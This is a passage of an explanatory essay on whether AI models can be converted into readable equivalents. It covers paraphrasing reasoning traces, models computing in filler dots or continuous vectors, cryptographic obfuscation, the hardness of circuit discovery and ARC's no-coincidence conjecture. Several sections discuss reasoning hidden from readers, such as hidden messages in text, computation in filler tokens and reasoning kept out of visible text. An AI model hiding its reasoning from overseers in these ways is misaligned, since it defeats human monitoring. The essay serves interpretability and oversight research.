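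The paraphrases also distorted what Claude had written. In one example, Claude computed the correct answer, −2, and wrote that it would double-check. The paraphrase described −2 as wrong before checking it. Accuracy held up anyway, so such remarks may not matter much.

However, Claude's reasoning was already readable. The experiment is evidence against a second message hidden in ordinary text, but it doesn't show whether a translator could make sense of reasoning that looks like gibberish.

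In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) took reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 about questions of timing and had another model write summaries of under 100 words and separate explanations. They then trained four small models on each kind of text. Three of the four were most accurate after training on the original reasoning. But the 25 people who read examples of that reasoning rated it about 3.4 out of 5 for interpretability, while separate groups rated the summaries and explanations between 4.2 and 4.6.

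This conversion made the text easier to read but lowered the models' accuracy somewhat. It also made the text much shorter, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell because the summaries changed R1's wording or just because they left out steps. Testing a full-length translation would distinguish between these explanations.

Roytburg and colleagues tested legibility by giving the first part of a reasoning text to a much weaker model and checking whether it could finish the problem. Across 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to write text that helped the weaker models slightly less, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in how much its text helped. But Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so strong performance doesn't require text that only the model that wrote it can use. The test didn't directly measure whether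 humans can understand the text.

### When the text is not the method

A translation could pass all these tests and still not explain the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on problems paired with a formal solver's steps. Some models were trained on the correct steps, and others on corrupted steps that had nothing to do with the problem. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, and the models trained on corrupted steps did better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Even models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.

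*Position* (2025) similarly reports that pretrained language models often gave correct answers after incorrect reasoning steps. We could translate such steps perfectly and still learn little about how the model found the answer.

Models can in fact do some reasoning while writing nothing meaningful at all. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) examined small models that learned to compute while writing filler tokens, and Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested much larger ones. They put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer, without training the models to use them:

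| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The filler's content hardly mattered as long as it was a regular sequence, which supports the explanation that filler helps by allowing extra computation. But filler doesn't replace written reasoning on every task. When Anthropic trained a base model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering harder maths problems, the model did poorly. The filler may have been too long, since Brauer and colleagues found that very long filler reduces the benefit.

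They also recovered the intermediate values the models had computed, succeeding 82 to 94 percent of the time. At each layer and filler position, they calculated which tokens the network's activity most resembled, subtracted the average over other questions, and had a language model choose from the top 50 candidates. For one sum, the intermediate values were 77 and 35, which the model added to get 112. When a model got a sum wrong, the two values were usually still present in its activity, but their sum was missing.

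To test whether the models used these values, the researchers copied the stored activity at the dots from one question into another. On questions that add a number to a recalled fact, this moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. So the dots carry some of the information used to produce the answer, though probably not all of it. The researchers chose only tasks with clear intermediate values, and problems without them would be harder to decode.

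### Reasoning in vectors

Filler tokens spread the model's computation over positions that look empty. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which goes further and drops the words altogether. It passes the vector (list of numbers) in the network's last layer straight back as the next input, instead of first turning it into a word as the network normally would. During training, vectors replace the written reasoning steps one after another until none are left.

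Hao and colleagues argue that a single vector can represent several possible next steps, which would let the model explore them in parallel. A translation would then have to list them all. In principle, a vector has room for this. GPT-2 Small, one of the models researchers use for these experiments, has vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a vector can hold about 12,000 bits, while one token from the model's vocabulary carries at most 16. Writing out everything one vector could hold might take nearly 800 tokens.

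In practice the difference seems much smaller. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, compared written reasoning with Coconut and with CODI, a later method that trains the vectors to match the internal activity of a model that reasons in words. The table gives accuracy on arithmetic word problems, with the average number of tokens and vectors per answer in brackets:

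| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8% (3) | 30.1% (4) |
| Written steps | 41.6% (31) | 59.4% (30) |
| Coconut | 33.1% (9) | 35.7% (10) |
| CODI | 42.2% (12) | 56.0% (13) |

(CODI's developers had reported 45.3 percent for Coconut on the Llama model, so the figure above may be too low.) With GPT-2, written steps give about the same accuracy as CODI and are two and a half times as long. So on these problems, a readable alternative performs similarly and is only moderately longer. But the two models were trained separately and may use different steps.

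Coconut looked better on a logic task, where it scored 98 percent with GPT-2, compared with 74 percent for written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe later stopped the reasoning early and found that on logic tasks Coconut and CODI almost always reached the same answer without using any of their vectors. They also trained models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. The advantage of vectors over immediate answers on logic tasks almost disappeared. That advantage seems to have come from the training, which is evidence against the idea that the vectors carry out a parallel search on these tasks.

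### Putting the vectors into words

The models did need some of their vectors for arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the tokens closest to each of Coconut's vectors on a problem in which Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The first vector's list includes 3 and 10, and the next vector is closest to 30. A later vector's list includes 5 and 8, followed by a vector closest to 40, and the last vector is closest to 70. This matches the solution a person would write: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70.

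Across the four models, a complete known solution of this kind appeared in 65 to 93 percent of correct answers. Solutions to other problems appeared in only 2 to 8 percent, so the length of the lists doesn't explain the matches. However, the search behind the high figures could also use numbers from the question. In three of the models, the vectors alone contained a complete solution only 8 to 17 percent of the time. They also rarely contained signs such as + or ×, so the reader has to supply them.

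A second method works without a known solution. It guesses a step, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the vector's result changes as the guess predicts. When each step had to pass one of three such checks, the method confirmed a whole chain of steps for 93 percent of the correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2. When each step had to pass all three, it did so for 67 percent. With the larger Llama model, Coconut's share fell by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's hardly changed.

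The training for both methods used step-by-step solutions to similar problems, so it isn't surprising that the vectors contain such steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn to reason in vectors during their initial training may be harder to decode. This may matter beyond small experiments, because researchers quoted in The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) say OpenAI's latest model appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text.

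Other researchers train the translation along with the model. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) rewards a model both for reaching the right answer and for turning its own vectors back into readable steps. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) replaces the vectors with discrete codes and uses a separate decoder. It reports that the decoded steps have the right mathematical logic but sometimes the wrong details, such as "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters", and treats these errors as trivial.

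The wrong names may not affect the answer, but they show that the decoder fills in what it can't recover. It could also fill in a missing step, and a plausible guess there would be much harder to notice than a wrong name. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also don't claim that their models use the decoded steps. A stronger test would replace the vectors with the decoded sentences, alter one step, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

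## Programs scrambled so that their simple form cannot be found

When researchers fail to produce a readable version of a model, they usually can't tell whether none exists or they haven't found it. Cryptographers study programs that certainly have a readable version, because they start with clear source code and scramble it on purpose. They then try to prove how little anyone could recover from the scrambled program.

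Cryptographers call the scrambler an *obfuscator*. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) describes it informally as a compiler that turns a program into one that does the same thing but is "unintelligible" in some sense. Programmers sometimes do this by hand, renaming variables and adding useless steps, but a patient reader can often undo it. Cryptographers want a guarantee that holds against every efficient method, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so they need an exact definition of "unintelligible".

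### What a scrambler can guarantee

The most ambitious definition of obfuscation, the *virtual black box*, requires that the scrambled code be no more useful than the ability to run the program on inputs of your choice and see the outputs. In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

The proof uses two programs and two secret strings, a and b. The first program outputs b if its input is a, and zeros otherwise. The second takes another program, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Anyone who has the first program's code can feed it to the second and get a 1, however thoroughly the obfuscator scrambled the code. Someone who can only query the first program has no code to feed in, and would have to guess a to learn anything. Combining the two gives a single program whose code always reveals something that its outputs don't.

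Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker requirement, *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO). Take any two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input. No efficient algorithm should be able to tell their scrambled versions apart. If C₀ and C₁ are the programs and A is an efficient algorithm that outputs 0 or 1, then:

−ε ≤ Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1] ≤ ε

The obfuscator makes random choices, so scrambling the same program twice gives different results. Raising a security setting makes the number ε shrink quickly but also makes the scrambled program larger. The obfuscator must run in polynomial time, so the scrambled program can be at most polynomially larger than the source. Theorists usually write programs as circuits, so size in this section means the number of logic gates, except where it refers to neurons.

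*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2024), a magazine article, introduces iO through polynomials. The expressions x(x + 2) and (x + 1)² − 1 both expand to x² + 2x, so someone who sees only the expanded form can't tell which expression it came from. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute such a standard form for programs in general. An iO scheme instead produces a "pseudo-canonical" form, which differs each time but looks the same to any efficient observer.

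A lookup table is also a standard form, because every program for the same function has the same table. Two different programs that correctly compute a chess endgame table produce the same entries, so the table contains no trace of either method. But lookup tables are exponentially large, and the difficulty is hiding the method in a program of reasonable size.

### Twenty years from definition to construction

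For years, nobody knew whether iO was possible. Researchers published many candidate schemes, but attackers broke one after another, according to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2020). The schemes relied on new assumptions that their designers had invented for them, and several of those assumptions turned out to be false.

In August 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction that is secure if four older assumptions hold. It appeared at a conference the following year. Each assumption states that no efficient algorithm can solve a particular problem:

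| Assumption | What must be hard, roughly |
|---|---|
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Telling linear equations with a small error in each from random numbers |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) | The same, but with a few large errors and no error in the other equations |
| Local pseudorandom generators | Telling a long string from a random one, when each bit depends on only a few bits of a shorter random string |
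| SXDH | Telling g^(xy) from a random element, given g^x and g^y, in certain groups |

The elimination method taught in school would solve the equations if they had no errors, but each step combines the errors of several equations until they hide the solution. Mathematicians have worked on problems like these for decades, and the roots of LPN go back to coding theory in the 1950s. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Lin, 2021) describes a later version that needs only three assumptions. Nobody has proved any of them, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, so the guarantee remains conditional.

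iO also takes an extreme amount of computation. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) states in the June 2026 revision of its abstract that iO "remains far from practical". The paper replaces one slow stage of earlier schemes with matrix multiplication and estimates that this makes the stage at least 2^118 (about 10^35) times faster. The other stages still take up most of the running time. The scheme also relies on newer and less tested assumptions, and researchers have found attacks on versions of one of them.

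Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* covers an interview with Suegami and a colleague from Machina iO, a team trying to build usable tools. It too describes truly practical iO as still a long way off. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) listed limits of the team's implementation, including that it encrypted only a built-in key, not the whole circuit, and that its settings might be too optimistic about security. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) describes the missing pieces as technically concrete, provided the assumptions hold. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists 64-bit obfuscation as a goal for 2026. At that size, a lookup table would need 2^64 rows, about 18 billion billion.

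### Existence without recovery

The two methods for modular addition show what iO would mean for conversion. Suppose someone writes the Clock and the Pizza as exact programs that return only the final answer, pads the shorter one with idle gates to match their sizes, and scrambles both. An analyst who tried a few sums would soon guess that each program computes (a + b) mod 113, and would then have a readable equivalent. But iO guarantees that no efficient algorithm could distinguish the scrambled Clock from the scrambled Pizza, so no efficient converter could always recover the original method.

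If a program was scrambled from short, clear source code, that source is a readable model with the same outputs. It also meets the size requirement, since it is normally shorter than the scrambled program. The scrambled program need not be conspicuously long. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme whose output is less than twice the size of the original for a large class of useful programs.

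It is less clear that the source is faithful in the stronger sense, which requires its inner steps to match those of the scrambled program. A program scrambled with Diamond iO multiplies large matrices that depend on the input bits, and nothing in it visibly corresponds to a variable in the source. Mapping one to the other would probably require secret numbers that the obfuscator used and then discarded. The source explains what the scrambled program does and where it came from, but arguably not how it gets its answers.

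Indistinguishability also doesn't rule out finding a readable equivalent, as the guess about modular addition shows. It hides only which of several equivalent programs was the original. A converter that always returned the shortest program for a function (with a fixed rule for ties) would itself be a perfect obfuscator, because it would turn the Clock and the Pizza into the same program. A converter judged only by outputs and length can therefore destroy information about how the original model worked, which is what someone interested in mechanism wants.

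### A converter that would do too much

A simpler argument shows that no efficient converter can always return a near-shortest equivalent, unless a very widely held belief in computer science is wrong. It needs no cryptography. Consider this circuit with three inputs:

(x OR y) AND (x OR NOT y) AND (NOT x OR z) AND (NOT x OR NOT z)

It outputs 1 only if all four brackets are 1, and this never happens:

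| Input | Bracket that is 0 |
|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 0 | x OR y |
| x = 0, y = 1 | x OR NOT y |
| x = 1, z = 0 | NOT x OR z |
| x = 1, z = 1 | NOT x OR NOT z |

The circuit has ten gates (four ORs, three ANDs and three NOTs). Its shortest equivalent is the constant 0, which we can count as one gate. If we change the last bracket to (NOT x OR y), the circuit outputs 1 only when x, y and z are all 1. Its shortest equivalent is then x AND y AND z, which has two gates. The two original circuits look similar, but it is immediately clear from their shortest forms which one can output 1.

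Now suppose that a converter takes any circuit C and quickly returns an exact equivalent R with:

size(R) ≤ k · (size of the shortest equivalent of C)

If C never outputs 1, the shortest equivalent has size 1, so R has at most k gates. So if R has more than k gates, C outputs 1 for some input. If R has k gates or fewer, it reads at most 2k inputs, and we can try every combination of their values. For k = 3, that takes at most 64 trials, even if C has millions of gates. The converter would therefore let us decide quickly whether a given circuit can output 1. Deciding that it never does is called *unsatisfiability*, and a fast method for this would prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

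A looser size limit wouldn't help. If C never outputs 1, its shortest equivalent is the single symbol 0, which is readable. Even if R could be as long as the square of the shortest possible length, it would still have to be one symbol long, because the square of 1 is 1.

The argument requires exact equivalence on every input. A circuit with 300 input bits can output 1 on just one of its 2^300 possible inputs and 0 on the rest. A converter allowed even a tiny error, averaged over inputs, could return the constant 0 both for that circuit and for one that never outputs 1, so its result would not show whether a circuit ever outputs 1. The argument therefore doesn't apply to researchers who accept such an error, but they lose any guarantee about rare inputs.

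It also rules out only a converter to near-shortest form. The claim about readable models allows R to be about as long as M, which may be far longer than necessary. A circuit made of a thousand brackets like those above is arguably readable part by part, since each bracket is a simple condition, although no one may know whether all the conditions can hold at once. But if "readable" means that a person can quickly tell whether R ever outputs 1, a converter to readable form faces the same difficulty, because the converter and the reader together would solve the problem.

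### Finding circuits in networks

Similar results exist for tasks that interpretability researchers attempt. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies networks made only of layers of ReLU neurons. It defines a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons together with the connections among them, and measures its size by the number of neurons. A *sufficient circuit* gives the same output as the whole network when the rest of the network is removed.

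A task is *local* if the circuit has to work only on some given inputs, and *global* if it has to work on every possible input. In the table, "hard" means that no efficient algorithm always succeeds unless P = NP.

| Task | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | Hard | Harder still |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| Find a few neurons that, if given their activity from another input, produce that input's output | Hard | Hard |
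| Find a few neurons, at least one of which is in every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
| Check that removing up to k neurons from a given set never changes the output | Hard, feasible for a small set | Hard, feasible for a small set and few input neurons |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Feasible | Unknown |
| Find neurons that respond to one group of inputs but not another | Feasible | Unknown |

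The proof for local sufficient circuits builds a network from the problem of deciding whether some group of k people at a party all know each other. The network has an input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pairs are active. For k = 3, a sufficient circuit therefore needs at least eight neurons: the input, the output, three people and three pairs. A circuit of exactly eight exists only if three people all know each other. Checking every group of three is easy, but nobody knows an efficient method for large k.

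This network has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Nor does limiting the size of the weights or the number of inputs and outputs. The task is feasible if the network is small enough to try every subset of its neurons, but even the 512 neurons in the modular addition network have 2^512 subsets, about 10^154. Adolfi and colleagues show that approximation is hard too, because no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or as close to the smallest size as we like in percentage terms.

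The global version is harder because even checking a proposed circuit may require going through every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits pass researchers' tests and then fail on other kinds of input.

One of the feasible tasks is to find a sufficient circuit with one neuron that we know is necessary. We can do this by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back, though many of the other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues say that a well-known automatic method, which Conmy and colleagues proposed in 2023, is suited to finding circuits of this kind, and that this would explain why it gives interesting results in some cases but often returns circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. Researchers can also translate several of the hard local tasks into satisfiability problems and use existing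 solvers, which often work well in practice even though the problems are hard in the worst case. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues the search for automatic methods with provable guarantees.

These results apply only indirectly to readable models. The network for the party puzzle is already readable, since every neuron stands for a person or a pair. The hard part is choosing the smallest subset of neurons. A readable model can also be something other than a subset of the original's neurons, such as the formula for modular addition. And a small circuit may be just as hard to understand as the network around it.

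### Trained networks are not scrambled programs

These results concern worst cases, in which the program was produced by an obfuscator or constructed by a mathematician. Trained networks are produced by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss. A task that is hard for some networks may be easy for nearly all the networks that training produces. The search that CORELS performs is also hard in general, but it was quick on the Broward County data.

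Typical cases aren't always easy, though. Cryptography depends on problems such as LWE, which researchers believe are hard for almost every random choice of equations. It is partly an empirical question whether reading trained networks is more like finding rule lists or solving LWE. No one has described trained networks precisely enough to prove an answer.

The best evidence that training doesn't scramble programs comes from looking inside trained networks. The intermediate values in Diamond iO are supposed to look random to anyone without the secret numbers, but simple linear probes can often read the intermediate values in trained networks. Researchers used such probes to find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, and researchers have also recovered the partial results that language models computed while writing dots. Trained networks also tolerate approximation. For example, the modular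 addition network still worked after simple polynomials replaced most of its neurons. Weight decay also pushed that network's training towards a shorter method.

However, probes can find only what researchers think to look for, and most of these successes involve small networks or familiar concepts. Wu and colleagues could verify their explanation for only about half of 100 networks trained on the same task. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, since automatic methods often give conflicting results and unfaithful circuits. This conclusion seems too strong, because existing methods could fail on networks where a better method would easily find circuits.

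Redundancy is one kind of structure that helps a search, because if many circuits in a network can do the same job, the search is more likely to find one. But the researcher then has several competing explanations and may not know which circuit the network normally relies on.

The argument about unsatisfiability also applies to training. Gradient descent is an efficient procedure, so, like a converter, it can't always find a near-shortest program for its task. We should therefore expect some trained networks to be longer than necessary, perhaps in ways that no efficient method can detect. This is much less severe than scrambling, in which an obfuscator starts with a short program and hides its method behind secret random choices. Developers can record a network's training data, random starting weights and every step of training. A converter could use all of these records, as Nanda and colleagues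 did when they followed the modular addition network through training.

Even if typical networks turned out to be hard to read, readable versions could still exist, so the difficulty wouldn't refute the conjecture that a network's surprising behaviour always has an explanation. But scrambled programs aren't evidence that trained networks have readable versions, because trained networks have no human-written source to recover. A trained network may be hard to read because its short form is hard to find, or because it stores so many separate facts and exceptions that it has no short form.

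## What an argument covering every model would have to prove

A successful conversion covers only one model, so to show that every high-performing model has a readable version, someone would need a general argument. It would probably have to establish four premises:

1. When a model performs well, something in its structure explains why.
2. The explanation divides into parts that people can handle.
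3. People can learn every one of those parts, including any alien concepts.
4. Someone can carry out the conversion at an affordable cost.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, a readable model exists, and if premise 4 is also true, someone could find it. Nobody has proved any of the four. The research group that has done most to make premise 1 precise doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for, so evidence for each premise separately doesn't necessarily support all four together.

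### Does good performance always have a reason?

Mathematicians often believe statements that nobody has proved. Most think, for example, that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. If 11 percent of the digits were 3s, that would be an outrageous coincidence. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

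A neural network that predicts text well is surprising in a similar way, because random weights would almost never do that. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to turn Gowers's idea into a conjecture precise enough to be true or false. The conjecture is about *reversible circuits*, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and the property in question is:

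P(C): no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a chance of about 2^(−n) of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is:

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about a thousand of them to produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10^445.

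Some circuits have the property anyway. If C flips every bit, for instance, the final zeros always become ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason, which a computer can check. More precisely, there is one efficient verifier that reads a circuit together with a string of advice, π, and behaves as follows:

- If the circuit has the property, some π of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
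- For 99 percent of random circuits, no π makes it accept.

One input is enough to show that a circuit lacks the property, but showing that it has the property may require checking every input. The 99 percent is important because if the verifier never made a mistake, π would be a short proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP = coNP means that whenever a counterexample is easy to check, there is also a short proof if no counterexample exists.

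Any circuit D with a single output bit can be turned into a larger circuit that reads three strings x, y and z. The larger circuit leaves the strings unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0, so it has the property exactly when D never outputs 1. (The post has this reversed in a footnote, apparently by mistake.) A perfect verifier would therefore provide short proofs of unsatisfiability for all circuits that never output 1.

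Because the verifier may sometimes be wrong, π can give a reason that falls short of a proof. Suppose a circuit ignores its first n bits and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Those 2n bits have 2^n combinations that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of breaking the property. On average, about one combination would break it, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 percent. Pointing out the ignored bits therefore makes the property unremarkable without proving that the circuit has it. The center (ARC) suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute its conjecture. It says that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable.

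ARC's circuits are only stand-ins for neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for networks to which the same reasoning applies. The estimate above assumes that the outputs for different inputs are independent, which is often false for random networks. It depends on the activation function, the simple function that each neuron applies to its input. Using an approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets both conditions. ReLU is never negative, so its average is above zero, but subtracting about 0.40 from it makes the average zero.

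Dunbar and Aaronson then restate ARC's conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose numbers are all negative. As printed, this doesn't seem surprising enough, because each input has about a 2^(−n) chance of giving an all-negative output. We would therefore expect about one such output per network, and about 37 percent of random networks would have none. A verifier can't accept all of those networks and also reject 99 percent of random networks. Requiring fewer outputs than inputs would presumably fix the statement. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but they think that if it is false, we should expect inscrutable circuits inside AI models.

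### An explanation as large as the network

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* makes a related claim about networks with any parameters, trained or not. We can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs, and more runs give a smaller error. According to ARC's *matching sampling principle*, an explanation of the network's structure always allows an estimate that is at least as good in the same time. For every architecture there is an estimator G, and for all parameters θ there is an explanation π, such that for any tolerance ε:

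size of π ≤ O(|θ|)

squared error of G ≤ ε² · (variance of the network's output)

running time of G ≤ O(1/ε²) runs of the network

O(|θ|) means at most a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, which is the kind of size limit the claim about readable models needs. G must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't defined formally. Roughly, G has to deduce the average from the network's structure, without assuming that a few test runs are typical. Because π could simply contain the average, the full version requires G to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, with the error averaged over them.

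Knowing a model's structure helps most when estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10^−18, so we would need about 10^18 test runs to expect one case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

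ARC accepts that some facts have no explanation. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits may depend only on the first ten and, by chance, output 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, π should identify the ten bits, and G has to try the combinations.

ARC writes that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because only an algorithm has to use it. That algorithm, G, receives the network's parameters along with the explanation π, so π doesn't replace the network. The matching sampling principle could therefore be true even if no network has a version that humans can understand.

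The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq gives a different argument for premise 1 in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a public debate from 2023. He points out that networks do well on inputs outside their training data, even when they have more parameters than training examples. A polynomial with as many coefficients as GPT-3 has parameters, fitted to the same text, would fail on anything new because it would amount to a lookup table. Bushnaq infers that the algorithm inside the network must have a description shorter than the network's weights.

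This inference is plausible but not certain. The standard theorems show that models with short descriptions tend to generalise, but the reverse claim, that models which generalise have short descriptions, is less well supported. For example, a program that stores all its training examples and copies the answer of the most similar one can also handle many new cases. Bushnaq's opponent, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, suggests that a chess network may have memorised endgames that have no short description. Bushnaq agrees that networks store some plain data, but he considers that part easy to understand because it works like a database.

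Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* gives a very different account of why training works, connecting machine learning to *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if no method gives its result faster than running every step. In one of his best-known examples, a row of black and white cells produces the next row, with each cell's new colour depending on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on one line, but nobody knows a shortcut for finding the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row. According to his publisher, the essay presents machine learning as a way of sampling natural complexity rather than building carefully engineered structures. If he is right, training may find processes that happen to give the right answers, and there may be no shorter account of why they do.

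ARC considers an extreme version of this, in which training checks random parameters until it finds a network whose average output is unusually high by chance. Nothing in that network's structure explains the high average, so π can only record that it is high. But luck on the training examples doesn't carry over to new ones. If a billion networks guess at random on yes-or-no questions, the luckiest will probably get about the first 30 right and then do no better than the others on the next 30.

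Success on new data is therefore good evidence of some structure, though describing that structure could take nearly as much space as the network itself. A rule can also be short even if its behavior is irreducible, as the row of cells shows. Someone could understand every word of the rule and still have to run it to find out what it does. Most people want more than that from a readable model.

### Tangled code and the cost of reading it

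Even if there is a reason a model works, it may be too complicated for people to understand. Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++, made this objection when Filan proposed translating networks into pseudocode. He predicted that training a human-level system only for capability would be like having a superhuman programmer write spaghetti code, and that the resulting pseudocode would have too many modules and interactions for any team to understand.

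Dai had run into a mild form of this problem in ordinary software. He once couldn't figure out a bug in a compression routine based on someone else's code, so he rewrote the routine completely. His version was easier to understand but significantly slower. He thought training a system to be both capable and understandable would be much harder than training it to be just capable, and perhaps impossible.

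Interactions between modules are probably a bigger problem than their number. If a thousand modules each exchange information with ten others, there are about 5,000 connections, which a team could document. If every module affects every other, there are 499,500 connections.

Filan hoped to keep the number down by adding a simple training penalty that favours understandable networks, as other researchers had done with small decision trees. Bushnaq thinks the order is already there but that researchers look for it in the wrong units. Someone who recorded what every transistor did in a running laptop would learn little by asking which transistors belong to the web browser. But if they could translate the record into program code, they would find several programs that hardly interact.

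Segerie's counterexample is a circuit in GPT-2 that predicts whether a sentence should continue with "John" or "Mary". Researchers' description of the circuit is already huge, yet it doesn't account for all of the model's performance. Bushnaq replies that the description divides the network into the wrong units. He grants that researchers have probably found the real algorithm in one case, the modular addition network. But nobody has yet found the units he has in mind in a language model, so his position rests mostly on a general expectation that things that work in many situations are simple.

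Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, objected to the cost of Filan's proposal. He estimated that people had spent about ten person-years understanding one image classifier. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, about 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train such a classifier. Shah thought the ratio might stay the same for larger networks if they were nicely modular, but that it would more likely increase.

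Filan replied that later projects would be cheaper because researchers had learned what to look for. He also argued that training costs grow faster than networks do. In one study of language models, the loss fell in proportion to (parameters)^−0.08 when the number of parameters was the limit, and to (training cost)^−0.05 when cost was the limit. Setting the two equal gives:

training cost ∝ (parameters)^1.6

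Filan wasn't sure that this step was legitimate, though Shah found the result reasonable. We can apply it to a network with 1,000 times as many parameters, whose training would cost about 63,000 times as much. Starting from Shah's ratio of 50,000, the new ratio depends on how fast the work of understanding grows:

| Work of understanding grows with | Increase in work | Cost of understanding compared with training |
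|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,000 times | 800 times |
| Parameters^1.6 | 63,000 times | 50,000 times |
| Parameters squared | 1,000,000 times | 790,000 times |

Nobody knows which row is right. Even the first is discouraging, since Shah considered a ratio of 100 too high to be practical and Filan agreed that it probably was.

They also disagreed about errors. Shah expected that people's descriptions of modules would be slightly wrong and the mistakes could hide serious problems. Filan suggested retraining each module separately to fit its description. He hoped any remaining errors would then be unrelated, so they would lower performance without combining into a catastrophe.

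Rare cases may be the hardest part of a model to describe. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) questions whether anyone could distil the terabytes of weights in an advanced model into a paragraph. If someone could, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. The article argues that much of a model's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule gets right. A compressed explanation leaves out these cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

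The article also describes a months-long analysis of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to perform one task, but these neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

This is a good argument against short summaries but a weaker one against the claim about readable models, because R may be as long as M and could include the rare cases one by one. The article's requirement that an explanation fit into one person's short-term memory is also much stricter than Filan's requirement that people understand each part separately.

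### How much a model can store

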